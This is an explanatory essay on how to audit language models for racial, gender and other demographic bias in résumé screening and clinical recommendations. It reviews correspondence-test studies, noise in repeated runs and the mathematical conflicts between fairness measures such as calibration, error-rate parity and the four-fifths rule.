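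## How can language models be audited when their training data are undisclosed?

Employers that screen résumés with a general-purpose language model, and hospitals that ask one for advice on diagnosis, usually have no training data to show an auditor, and they did not choose the model's target. The auditor can still test the model's behavior by changing the name on a résumé or the description of a patient and checking whether the answer changes.

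### Objectives the employer didn't choose

Developers train most language models in two stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. As Webster notes in *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025, revised 2026), this text comes from the internet instead of one company's hiring records, and it carries stereotypes and historical inequities. Most developers don't publish the text, including most makers of open-weight models, whose finished parameters anyone can download.

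Even with access to a language model's training text, an auditor couldn't check it like hiring records, which show who got the job and so let the auditor compare outcomes between groups. Web pages don't record such outcomes, and a low score for one applicant could reflect patterns across millions of pages.

In the second stage, people or other models rate the model's answers, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. A common version maximises

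$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D(\pi, \pi_0)$$

where *r* is the predicted rating of answer *y* to prompt *x*. The second term penalises the new model π for moving too far from the first-stage model π₀, and β sets the size of the penalty. The value judgements are mostly in *r*. Raters may have rewarded answers for being helpful, polite or careful about race, but an employer usually can't see their full instructions or work out how they affect the score of an accountant's résumé.

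The employer contributes only a prompt, such as a request to rate how suitable a candidate is for an interview. An auditor can ask the employer to justify that wording, but can't retrain the model on a different target to see which candidates would rank higher.

### A test with 24,024 pairs of applicants

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted the correspondence studies that researchers run on human employers. They took 6,006 advertisements for entry-level jobs at large US companies and created four pairs of applicants for each. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. They prompted the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone screen.

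Most pairs get the same answer twice and reveal nothing about the gap. The informative ones are the discordant pairs, in which only one applicant passes. If *b* is the number of pairs in which only the White-coded name passes, and *c* the number in which only the Black-coded name does, the gap is *b* − *c* divided by the number of pairs. McNemar's test checks whether *b* and *c* differ by more than chance would explain:

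$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

If race made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to fall either way. For GPT-3.5-turbo, *b* was 953 and *c* was 443, a gap of 510 out of 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. The statistic is about 186, and anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. GPT-oss-120b had twice as many discordant pairs, but they split almost evenly, 1,382 to 1,421, so its statistic is only 0.5.

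These are the results for all 14 models. A positive gap favours White-coded names or men, and "n.s." means the gap was not statistically significant.

| Model | Share passed in the race test | Only White-coded name passed | Only Black-coded name passed | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 (n.s.) | −5.80 |
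| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 404 | 571 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 428 | 467 | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | 926 | 1,016 | −0.37 | −0.03 (n.s.) |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | 786 | 881 | −0.40 | Not tested |
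| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | 543 | 792 | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 (n.s.) | +0.11 (n.s.) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, passed White-coded names and men more often. None of the 13 later models did so to a significant degree. Nine of them passed Black-coded names more often, and four had no significant racial gap. Seven of the nine gaps remain significant after a correction for testing 14 models. (The paper dates Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, a year before its release, so either the date or the model's name is wrong.)

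All of the racial gaps would pass the four-fifths rule easily. GPT-3.5-turbo's impact ratio for race is about 0.98, and the ratio for Llama-3.1-8B, which had the largest racial gap, is about 0.93. But because GPT-3.5-turbo passed 91% of applicants, its 2-point gap means it rejected Black-coded names about a quarter more often than White-coded ones. Claude 3 Haiku's gender gap would narrowly fail the rule, since men passed about 79% as often as women.

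### Does later training explain the reversal?

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' second-stage training changed between 2023 and 2024, first pushing models towards favouring minority applicants and later towards neutrality. This is a hypothesis, because they didn't compare any model before and after that training. GPT-3.5-turbo had also been trained on human ratings, and newer models differ from it in their training text, size and design. The study included only one model from 2023, so it can't show whether others from that year had the same bias.

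The researchers also point out that the race and gender gaps are correlated across models, which would fit a single cause, but the correlation depends on GPT-3.5-turbo. Calculated from the published gaps, it is about 0.31 for the 13 models with both results and about −0.07 when GPT-3.5-turbo is excluded.

Some developers of open-weight models release both the first-stage and the finished version. A researcher could give both versions the same pairs of applicants and compare the probabilities they assign to "yes" and "no". If the gap between paired applicants appears only in the finished version, later training is the likely cause.

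The design has other limits. Gao and colleagues used a single prompt, required one-word answers and switched off step-by-step reasoning in the GPT-5 family, which an employer might well leave on. The prompt gave the company, job title, location and date but didn't describe the work, so the models had little to judge applicants against. That may partly explain why the share of applicants they passed ranged from 13% to 91%. Gao and colleagues don't explain why GPT-oss-120b passed 13% in the race test but 45% in the gender test.

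### Why other studies find other patterns

Not every study of models from before 2024 has found that they favoured men. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested seven models, most of them from 2023, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three versions of Llama 2. It used 120 real résumés with men's and women's names, or with neutral names followed by pronouns such as "(she/her)". Across all the models, women were 14% more likely than men with identical résumés to get a "yes".

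The models were also asked how qualified each candidate was and what salary to offer. Most of them rated women as more qualified but offered them less money, though GPT-4 and Gemini were exceptions on pay. The largest gap was in one model's offers for consulting jobs, where women were offered 89 cents for every dollar offered to men. Across all industries, the gap was under 3 cents. An employer that tested only the hiring question would miss the pay gap, so an auditor should test every question the employer plans to ask the model.

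Gerszberg and colleagues tried to reduce bias by asking the model to explain its answer or reminding it to treat everyone fairly. Neither worked consistently, but asking for an explanation cut the share of candidates hired by 15% to 40%. A change of prompt can therefore affect applicants more than the bias it was meant to fix. The researchers measured bias as one minus a p-value, which doesn't show how large a gap is.

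The wording of the job advertisement can also affect an audit's results. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, asked six small open-weight models how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate, on a scale from 1 to 10. When advertisements used words such as "collaborative" and "supportive", the average score was 7.53 for women and 7.11 for men. With words such as "competitive" and "decisive", the averages fell to 6.72 for women and 6.85 for men. An auditor who used only one kind of advertisement could therefore report a bias toward women or toward men, depending on the wording.

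For race, they compared inclusive wording, such as "equal employment opportunity", with phrases that can signal exclusion, such as "seamless cultural fit":

| Candidate | Inclusive wording | "Cultural fit" wording | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | −1.00 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | −2.20 |
| Asian American | 8.26 | 6.69 | −1.57 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | −1.97 |

Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe the larger drops in non-White candidates' scores as a penalty. But White candidates had the lowest average score under both wordings, so the "cultural fit" language reduced the other groups' average advantage without reversing it. One model, Mistral, did score non-White candidates 1.27 points lower than White candidates under that wording.

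These effects are much larger than those in Gao and colleagues' test, probably because the two studies were designed differently. Kitahara and Yamaguchi stated each candidate's race or sex outright and gave no work history, so almost nothing else could affect the score. Gao and colleagues used names and full profiles, and left out the job description. When the models saw only a job title, Kitahara and Yamaguchi found no significant effect of wording on the gender results.

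Averages can hide further differences. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an audit by An and colleagues, using more than 360,000 résumés, in which leading models scored Black men lower and Black women higher, effects that would partly cancel in an overall figure for race. They also cite Wilson and Caliskan, who found that White-associated names were favored in 85% of comparisons. The models in that study ranked résumés by how closely their text matched a job posting rather than answering a question, so training on rated answers may have affected them less.

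### Can the model judge a résumé at all?

A model that accepts every applicant has no gap between groups. Webster therefore tested whether eight chatbot services, in 13 versions, could distinguish suitable applicants from unsuitable ones. He wrote three résumés, one each for jobs in finance, human resources and fraud prevention, and had each service score every résumé from 1 to 100 for all three jobs. He removed the names for this test.

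For the HR job, the fast version of ChatGPT gave the HR résumé 83, the fraud résumé 61 and the finance résumé 24. The fast version of Grok gave the same résumés 92, 92 and 89. In Webster's separate test with names, Grok had given every racial and gender group identical scores for the finance and HR jobs, a result that would look like perfect fairness in an ordinary bias audit.

Webster also submitted two résumés from service workers for a finance director job. One was well written but irrelevant. The other used financial terms in nonsensical contexts, such as overhearing conversations about working capital. Grok gave the first résumé 15 and the second 92, and one version of Mistral's chatbot gave them 10 and 89.5. The fast versions of ChatGPT and Gemini gave both résumés equally low scores. Grok's scores did vary with the content, but they seemed to follow keywords rather than experience.

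Other services were more competent but less even-handed. The fast version of Gemini, which wasn't misled by the keywords, scored the HR résumé 14.9 points lower with a White man's name than with no name, while names from the other groups lowered the score by 3.3 to 6.0 points. For the fraud job, where the applicant was underqualified, adding a name from any of the six groups lowered the score by 8 to 24 points. An auditor who compared only named résumés would miss that general drop.

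These were free services from mid-2025, and current models would probably do better. The evidence also comes from only a few résumés. But mismatched and keyword-filled résumés are easy to write, and it makes sense to run this test before a bias audit.

### Varying the patient

Medical audits use the same method. In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (2024), Omar, Soffer and colleagues wrote 500 emergency cases with the help of one language model and gave them to nine others. Each case came in 24 versions, one with no description of the patient's identity and 23 with a label such as "Black", "unhoused" or "high-income". Each model answered four questions about every version, covering urgency, tests, treatment and mental health assessment, for a total of 432,000 answers.

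The largest differences were in mental health. GPT-4o was 73% more likely to recommend an assessment for an unhoused patient than for the same patient without a label. Models also recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients. Differences in urgency were much smaller. Across all nine models, the labels with a significant effect, including "Black" and "unhoused", raised the share of cases classed as urgent by less than 2 percentage points.

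The published version of the study expanded to 1,000 cases and more than 1.7 million answers and found similar patterns in all nine models, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) has since applied the method to 100 cases of dizziness, with 33 labelled versions of each.

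Questions with a known right answer can give a more reassuring result. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested three models on 286 cases, varying the patient's race and sex. GPT-5's accuracy on written cases stayed between 80.5% and 82.3% across the groups and prompts tested. This is consistent with the emergency studies, because a model can diagnose every group equally well and still recommend different care, since recommendations leave more room for judgement.

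Results also depend on the model and the task. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, Qwen suggested less pain medication for women, while Baichuan underrepresented ethnic minorities in the teaching cases it wrote.

An auditor can indirectly examine what a model learned from undisclosed text by asking it to invent patients. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) had two models write 36,000 cases covering 18 conditions and compared the patients' race and gender with US statistics. Both models overrepresented Black patients for most conditions, with a median misrepresentation of 44% for o3-mini and 31% for DeepSeek-R1. This method can reveal a skewed association between race and disease, but not whether the association came from the text or from later training, or whether it affects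 the care the model recommends.

### Separating bias from noise

*Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* reports that adding demographic details to a request about a dental X-ray changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's diagnosis in 14.1% of comparisons, GPT-5.4's in 7.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's in 3.2%. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so to interpret these figures, an auditor needs to know how often each model's diagnosis changes when the same request is repeated.

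In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) call the rate at which identical runs disagree the instability floor, and they released a tool, FairMedAgent, for measuring it. Suppose a model recommends admitting a borderline patient in 7 of 10 identical runs. There are 45 ways to pair those runs, and 7 × 3 = 21 of them pair a "yes" with a "no", so the floor for this case is 21/45, or about 47%. If an auditor described this patient once as a man and once as a woman, two different answers would be almost no evidence of bias.

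A real bias raises the rate of changed answers above the floor by surprisingly little. If a model recommends admission with probability *p*₁ for one description and *p*₂ for the other, the two answers differ with probability

$$\frac{f_1 + f_2}{2} + (p_1 - p_2)^2, \qquad f = 2p(1-p)$$

where each *f* is the floor for one description. Suppose 100 similar patients each have a 60% chance of admission when described as men and 40% when described as women. That is a large bias. The floor is 48% for both descriptions, and the answers differ for 52% of patients, only 4 points more. An auditor who compared those two figures could easily dismiss the bias as noise.

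The discordant pairs make it much clearer. On average, 36 patients would get a bed only as men and 16 only as women. McNemar's test gives a statistic of 6.9, and a value this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend testing the direction of changes in this way, although opposite effects in different cases can still cancel out.

Gao and colleagues tested the direction of the differences, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the significant gaps they found. But an auditor can't determine from the number of discordant pairs how many applicants passed or failed because of their name. Some of GPT-5.4-mini's 1,775 discordant pairs may be noise, and others may be real effects that cancel out.

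Bellibatlu and colleagues measured the floor, meaning how often a model's decisions differ between identical runs. They ran 16 invented cases ten times each through a clinical agent, a language model that assessed urgency, ordered tests, received fixed results, decided on admission, prescribed drugs and wrote up the case, in that order. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the six decisions they tracked differed in 8.7% of comparisons between identical runs. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. The prompt gave no criteria for that caution, so some of the variation may reflect a vague question. Across six models, the overall floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, with no clear relation to the model's size or maker.

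Their own pilot shows how noise can be mistaken for a finding. They changed the description of the patient in four cases and tracked six decisions in each. Describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid changed 6 of the 24 decisions, but repeating the original description word for word changed 5. They later found that this comparison was flawed, because they had reworded one step of the prompt for the original version after the model declined the first request. They do not claim that the pilot shows bias.

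Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of answers, to 0 can reduce noise. This removed all disagreement in three of four models that the researchers ran on their own computer, but a model hosted by an outside company still gave inconsistent answers in 2.3% of comparisons. Setting the temperature to 0 can also change what the audit measures. Suppose a model would answer "yes" with probability 51% for one name and 49% for another. In normal use the gap is 2 points. At temperature 0 the model always gives the likelier answer, so the first applicant always passes and the second always fails. Gao and colleagues used temperature 0, so the gaps they found may not match those of an employer that uses another setting.

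Bellibatlu and colleagues propose a procedure that would also work for hiring models:

1. Run every version of each case several times, in random order, with nothing else changed.
2. Calculate how often the answer changes for each decision separately, because an average hides large differences between them.
3. Report that rate beside the floor for both versions, and test the direction of the changes.
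4. Use the settings of the system in actual use, and state what they are.

The floor also affects how many cases an audit needs. If a model has an 8.7% floor and no bias, an auditor needs about 289 cases to expect 25 discordant pairs. For the intensive care decision, which rarely changed, the auditor needs 1,125. The study's 16 cases were enough to show that noise matters, but not to estimate the floor for each decision precisely.

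### When should the answer change?

Changing an applicant's name should never change a model's answer in hiring, but a patient's identity is sometimes medically relevant. A doctor who sees a young woman with abdominal pain should consider pregnancy, and a patient with nowhere to sleep may need a hospital bed for an injury that others could manage at home. Some of the differences that Omar and colleagues found for unhoused patients could be good care, although according to the summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, clinical reasoning and guidelines didn't support the differences in the models' answers.

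An auditor can leave out cases where identity matters. The radiology researchers excluded 44 of their 330 cases because the diseases were much more common in one sex. This makes the remaining results easier to interpret, but the test wouldn't detect a model that relies too heavily on sex in the excluded cases.

Bellibatlu and colleagues instead list in advance which differences they would accept, and in which direction. For patients with limited English, they accept an earlier follow-up appointment or more referrals, but not a later appointment or fewer referrals. They make no exception for insurance when the decision concerns pain relief or urgency, since an audit should catch such differences. They also make no exception for age, because hospitals both underestimate the urgency of older patients' conditions and overtreat people near the end of life. Writing the list before seeing any results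 is sensible, because it's easy to think of a medical excuse for a difference afterwards. However, the list reflects the researchers' judgement, and clinicians haven't yet approved it.

Differences between acceptable answers can also form an unfair pattern. Suppose either a mild or a stronger painkiller would be reasonable for a broken wrist. If a model consistently gives men the stronger one and women the mild one, no single prescription is wrong, but women get less pain relief. FairMedAgent includes a measure of this pattern that counts changes only when both answers fall within a range clinicians accept. The measure can't be used yet because the ranges need expert review. So far, one geriatrician has looked at four draft ranges, two of them outside her specialty.

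Those ranges would come from published guidelines, which reflect the same health system whose disparities the audit is meant to detect. If the guidelines set the ranges for pain relief too low for everyone, a model that recommends too little for all patients equally will pass the audit.

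## Which measure of fairness should an audit use, and who chooses it?

Two auditors can examine the same model using the same data and disagree about whether it is fair because they compared different rates. Mathematics limits which rates can be equal at once, but people still have to decide which matter most.

### What each measure asks for

Supporters of equal selection rates think each group should get jobs in proportion to its share of applicants, or that the employer should at least explain any difference. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers this measure well suited to employment and admissions. It suits diagnosis badly, because a model that flagged men and women for breast cancer at the same rate would either send many men for pointless scans or miss many women's tumours.

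Other people think a capable applicant should be as likely to get an interview, and an ill patient as likely to be diagnosed, whichever group they belong to. To check this, the auditor compares false negative rates between groups. The same argument applies to false positives, since a healthy patient's group should not raise their chance of a needless biopsy.

A third view is that a score should mean the same thing for everyone, a property called calibration. If a score of 30% meant a 20% risk for men and a 40% risk for women, a doctor would have good reason to treat a man and a woman with the same score differently. For yes-or-no decisions, the matching measure is precision, the share of flagged people who are ill.

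### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova derived an identity that links these rates. Let *p* be the base rate, meaning the share of a group that is ill. Ill people whom the model flags make up *p*(1 − FNR) of the group, where FNR is the false negative rate. If PPV is the precision, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms for each of them. Dividing by the healthy share of the group, 1 − *p*, gives the false positive rate:

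$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

Suppose a model has a precision of 80% and a false negative rate of 20% in both groups, but half of group A is ill and only a fifth of group B. For 1,000 people in each group, the numbers have to be:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 500 | 200 |
| Ill and flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Healthy | 500 | 800 |
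| Healthy and flagged | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A healthy person in group A is four times as likely to get a false alarm as a healthy person in group B. To cut group A's false alarm rate to 5% and keep precision at 80%, the model could flag only 25 healthy people and 100 ill ones, so it would miss 400 of the 500 who are ill. The hospital could instead accept error rates of 20% in both groups. Group B would then have 160 false alarms and 160 correct ones, so alerts would be right half the time in group B and 80% of the time in group A.

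The identity came out of a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The developer, Northpointe, replied that Black and white defendants with a high-risk rating were equally likely to reoffend. Both claims were correct, and equal precision made unequal error rates unavoidable because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended. Chouldechova calculated that to match the false positive rates at equal precision, the tool would have to miss about 70% of Black defendants who reoffended.

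Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores. They asked for calibration in each group, the same average score for ill people in both groups, and the same average score for healthy people in both groups. Call those two averages *a* and *b*. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

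$$p\,a + (1-p)\,b = p$$

If this holds for two different values of *p*, then *a* must be 1 and *b* must be 0. Every ill person gets a score of 1 and every healthy person a score of 0, which is perfect prediction. Otherwise, all three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem also applies to human judgement, so replacing the model with a doctor or recruiter doesn't avoid the conflict. Chouldechova's identity allows one more exception, since a model that never raises a false alarm can have equal precision and equal error rates across groups even if it misses some illnesses.

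Setting a different threshold for each group moves the inequality from one measure to another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with a calibrated score and base rates of 50% in group A and 30% in group B. With a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, the false negative rates are 28.2% in group A and 52.6% in group B, and the false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%. Lowering group B's threshold to 0.3 brings its false negative rate to 26.6% and its false positive rate to 26.9%, close to group A's rates. But by Chouldechova's identity, precision in group B falls from 68.5% to about 54%, compared with 73.1% in group A.

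*Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty* (Reich, 2021) shows that uncertain predictions often give groups with lower base rates fewer false positives and fewer true positives, even when the model doesn't use group membership. In hiring, where "positive" means suitable, capable members of the group with the lower base rate are then more likely to be turned down than equally capable people from the other group.

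An equal rate isn't always an improvement, either. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that a group's false positive rate can fall without anyone being treated better. In the example above, the hospital could test another 1,500 people from group A who are obviously healthy. If the model correctly clears them all, the false positive rate drops from 20% (100 in 500) to 5% (100 in 2,000), but the same 100 people still get false alarms.

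All of this assumes that the labels are right. Suppose again that 20% of each group is ill, but doctors record 90% of cases in group A and 60% in group B. The records show base rates of 18% and 12%, so an auditor might conclude that the measures have to conflict, although the true base rates are equal. Chouldechova warns of a similar problem with crime data. US police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many people recorded as not reoffending may have done so. If the police catch one group more often than another, a fairness test based on those data can mislead.

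### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule is the best-known threshold for unequal selection. If an employer selects 90% of white applicants and 67% of Black applicants, the impact ratio is 67/90, or 0.74. The practice fails the rule because this ratio is below 0.8.

Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, trace the rule to guidelines that US agencies issued in 1978. The agencies meant it as a rough way to decide which employers to examine more closely, not as a definition of discrimination. Courts have mostly refused to treat it as one. An employer with a ratio above 0.8 can still be found to have discriminated, and a ratio below 0.8 doesn't always establish even an initial case.

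The four-fifths rule is losing its official backing. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to rescind the selection standards in those guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* describes an earlier stage, when the proposal went to the White House for review. Employers have lost a benchmark, but they can still be liable under Title VII for a practice that has unequal effects.

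Raghavan and Kim's objections would apply whatever the rule's legal status. One objection is that the rule ignores sample size. Suppose two firms, one with 100 applicants of each sex and the other with 10, each hire 30% of men and 20% of women, a ratio of 0.67. If the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have indicated a disadvantage for men instead. Even at the larger firm, a gap that size would arise by chance about one time in ten.

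Courts therefore also test for statistical significance, which has the opposite weakness. With 100,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 50% and 49.5% differ significantly, though their ratio is 0.99. A very large employer will probably have some significant gap whatever it does, and a small employer can discriminate without producing one.

The result also depends on how selective the employer is. An employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants fails the rule, with a ratio of 0.75, while one that hires 90% and 73% passes, with a ratio of 0.81. For every 1,000 Black applicants, closing the gap would take 5 more hires at the first employer and 170 at the second.

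The ratio also depends on who counts as an applicant. Suppose a firm hires 30 of 100 men and 15 of 50 women, so the ratio of women's hiring rate to men's is 1. If it then advertises more widely, attracts 50 more women with less experience and hires 5 of them, it employs more women but its ratio falls to 0.67. Some software searches a website for the ten people who best match a job, so there are no applicants to count. The pool could be everyone on the site, everyone in the industry or everyone with the right qualifications, and each choice can give a different ratio.

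### Using the rule to build a model

Raghavan and Kim worry more about developers who use the rule while building a model. These developers commonly test the model, remove the inputs that contribute most to any gap, retrain it and repeat until it passes. They may learn very little about why the gap arose.

A model that picks people at random would also pass an impact ratio test. Suppose 40 of 100 applicants in each group are suitable, and a model shortlists 40 from each. In group A, 36 of those it picks are suitable. In group B, it picks at random, so only about 16 are suitable. The impact ratio is a perfect 1, but the model rejects 10% of the suitable people in group A and about 60% in group B. The group B recruits will also do worse on average, which may confirm a manager's prejudices.

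Whether a model passes the test also depends on the test data. A developer can add well-qualified members of a disadvantaged group until the ratio looks acceptable, or use a dataset too small for any gap to be statistically significant. Even an honest developer has to guess who will apply, and a model that passes in New York may fail in Atlanta. A regulator can't easily solve this by supplying a standard dataset, because some models use video interviews and others use questionnaires.

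Raghavan and Kim would keep comparing selection rates but require developers to report three more things before anyone uses the model:

1. Predictive validity, or how well the model predicts the label. This should include results at the threshold the employer will use.
2. Differential validity, which is the same information for each group separately. This would have exposed the random picks in group B.
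3. Subgroup calibration, or whether people with the same score have the same outcomes in each group.

They also want developers to document how they defined the label and to check whether the best model for one group differs greatly from the best model for another. A large difference is a reason to look at the labels more closely, because it can mean that similar people got different labels, though it can also have an innocent explanation.

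These tests work best before deployment, when the developer has outcomes for everyone in the dataset. Afterwards, the employer knows who applied but never finds out how the rejected applicants would have performed. An auditor needs to test at both stages, and Raghavan and Kim argue that passing the earlier audit shouldn't protect an employer from later claims.

Raghavan also co-wrote the theorem showing that calibration and balanced scores usually conflict. The proposal is consistent with that theorem because it would require developers to report these measures, not equalise them. The proposal would give a regulator much better information, but no rule for deciding which gaps are acceptable.

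### When group membership is missing or guessed

An auditor can't compare groups without knowing who belongs to them. Suppose an employer selects 200 of 400 applicants who say they belong to group A and 40 of 100 who say they belong to group B. The ratio of group B's selection rate to group A's is 0.8. Another 50 applicants left the question blank, and the employer selected 10 of them. If those 10 were all from group A and the 40 it rejected were all from group B, the ratio would be 0.56. If the 10 were from group B and the 40 from group A, it would be 1. Missing answers from one in eleven applicants can therefore move the ratio anywhere from 0.56 to 1, and an auditor should report that range.

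US regulators are about to have less of this information. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) reports that the EEOC also voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex each year. The EEOC had used those figures for six decades to look for signs of discrimination.

Auditors who lack data on race often guess it from surnames and addresses. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, describe the usual formula:

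$$\text{chance of belonging to group } k = \frac{n_k\,h_k}{\sum_j n_j\,h_j}$$

Here *n* is the share of people with the surname who belong to a racial group, *h* is the share of that group's members who live in the neighbourhood, and the sum covers every group. Suppose 40% of people with a surname are Black and 60% are white, and a neighbourhood has 3 in 10,000 of the country's Black residents and 1 in 10,000 of its white residents. Someone with that surname who lives there has a 1.2/(1.2 + 0.6), or 67%, chance of being Black, and the auditor would probably label them Black.

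When an auditor guesses applicants' race, wrong guesses mix the groups together. Suppose an employer selects 50% of white applicants and 36% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.72. If 75% of the people the auditor labels Black are Black, and 85% of those labelled white are white, the measured rates will be about 39.5% and 47.9%. The measured ratio rises to 0.82, so the employer passes the four-fifths rule when it should fail.

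Xin and colleagues measured this effect using the records of about 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their own race. The formula, with first names added, labelled about a third of Black voters as white. The researchers matched each voter to the average car insurance premium for people of the same age and sex in their postcode area. When they grouped voters by stated race, the matched premiums were about $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for white voters. When they mixed the groups as the formula's guesses had, and changed nothing else, the gap fell to $1.71.

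But when they compared the actual premiums using guessed race, the gap grew to $3.42. The formula's errors tend to put people in the group that dominates their neighbourhood, so guessed race partly measures where someone lives, which also affects premiums. For Asian voters, the gap shrank from $2.04 to $1.77. Since guessed race can widen a gap as well as narrow it, an auditor can't assume that it always understates a disparity.

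I expect the mixing to happen in hiring too, but the enlargement to be weaker. The enlargement would be weaker because everyone of the same age and sex in a postcode area had the same premium in this study, while employers have many other reasons for choosing people. An employer can avoid both problems by asking applicants to state their race voluntarily, or by having a trusted third party hold the answers and run the comparison.

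### Can group measures harm the people they protect?

Coots and colleagues argue that equalising rates between groups can leave every group worse off. Their main example is lung cancer screening, where a scan is worthwhile for a typical patient whose risk is above 2%. They used a risk model and data from a US screening trial to calculate the effects of a hospital adjusting that threshold for each group to equalise either the screening rates or the shares of cancers missed.

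| Group | Share with a risk above 2% | Threshold for equal screening rates | Cancers missed at 2% | Threshold for equal miss rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 62% | 2.0% | 13% | 2.1% |
| Black | 74% | 2.6% | 10% | 2.3% |
| Hispanic | 36% | 1.2% | 44% | 1.1% |
| Asian | 35% | 1.2% | 28% | 1.3% |

To equalize screening rates, the hospital would have to deny scans to Black patients with a risk between 2% and 2.6%, who could expect to benefit. It would also have to scan Hispanic and Asian patients with a risk as low as 1.2%, even when the scan is more likely to harm them than help. These cutoffs imply that a missed cancer is 37 times as bad as a false alarm for a Black patient and 82 times as bad for an Asian one, a difference that is hard to justify.

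This is a strong argument against equalising rates in screening, provided the risk estimates are accurate for each group. Nobody loses a scan because someone else gets one, so a hospital can offer scans to everyone who would benefit.

Defenders of group measures reply that accurate predictions can preserve past injustice. Raghavan and Kim call tests of selection rates aspirational because the tests direct attention to a world without large differences between groups and make employers justify the differences that exist now. These tests also don't depend on labels, so if managers have underrated one group for years, the gap in selection rates may be an auditor's only warning.

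The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because past disadvantage has opposite effects in the two settings. Worse access to healthcare and more exposure to carcinogens raise a group's risk of lung cancer, so its members get more scans under a single threshold. In hiring, worse schools and biased managers lower a group's scores, so fewer of its members get jobs. Coots and colleagues' case against group measures is therefore much weaker in hiring, where the labels are also less reliable and hiring one applicant means rejecting another. But hiring people who can't do the work doesn't help them. A gap in selection rates is a good reason to investigate the target, the labels and the recruitment process before adjusting the scores.

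### Who should choose?

The employer or clinician could choose the measure, since they know what the decision is for. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, while a physician who applies one threshold to a score needs it to be calibrated. Psychologists who design hiring tests have long weighed accuracy against unequal effects case by case, and Raghavan and Kim think something is lost when software does this automatically. But an employer also wants to avoid being sued, so if it can choose the measure after seeing the results, it will be tempted to choose one it passes.

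A regulator can prevent that by fixing one measure for everyone in advance, but this has drawbacks. Developers turned the four-fifths rule, a rough guide for investigators, into a target, and a single vote can withdraw it even though employers have used it for almost fifty years. A regulator would also struggle to choose one measure for both cancer screening and warehouse jobs. It could instead require each employer or hospital to state, before the audit begins, its measure, its reasons and the largest gap it will accept, much as New York City already requires an audit of hiring software before use.

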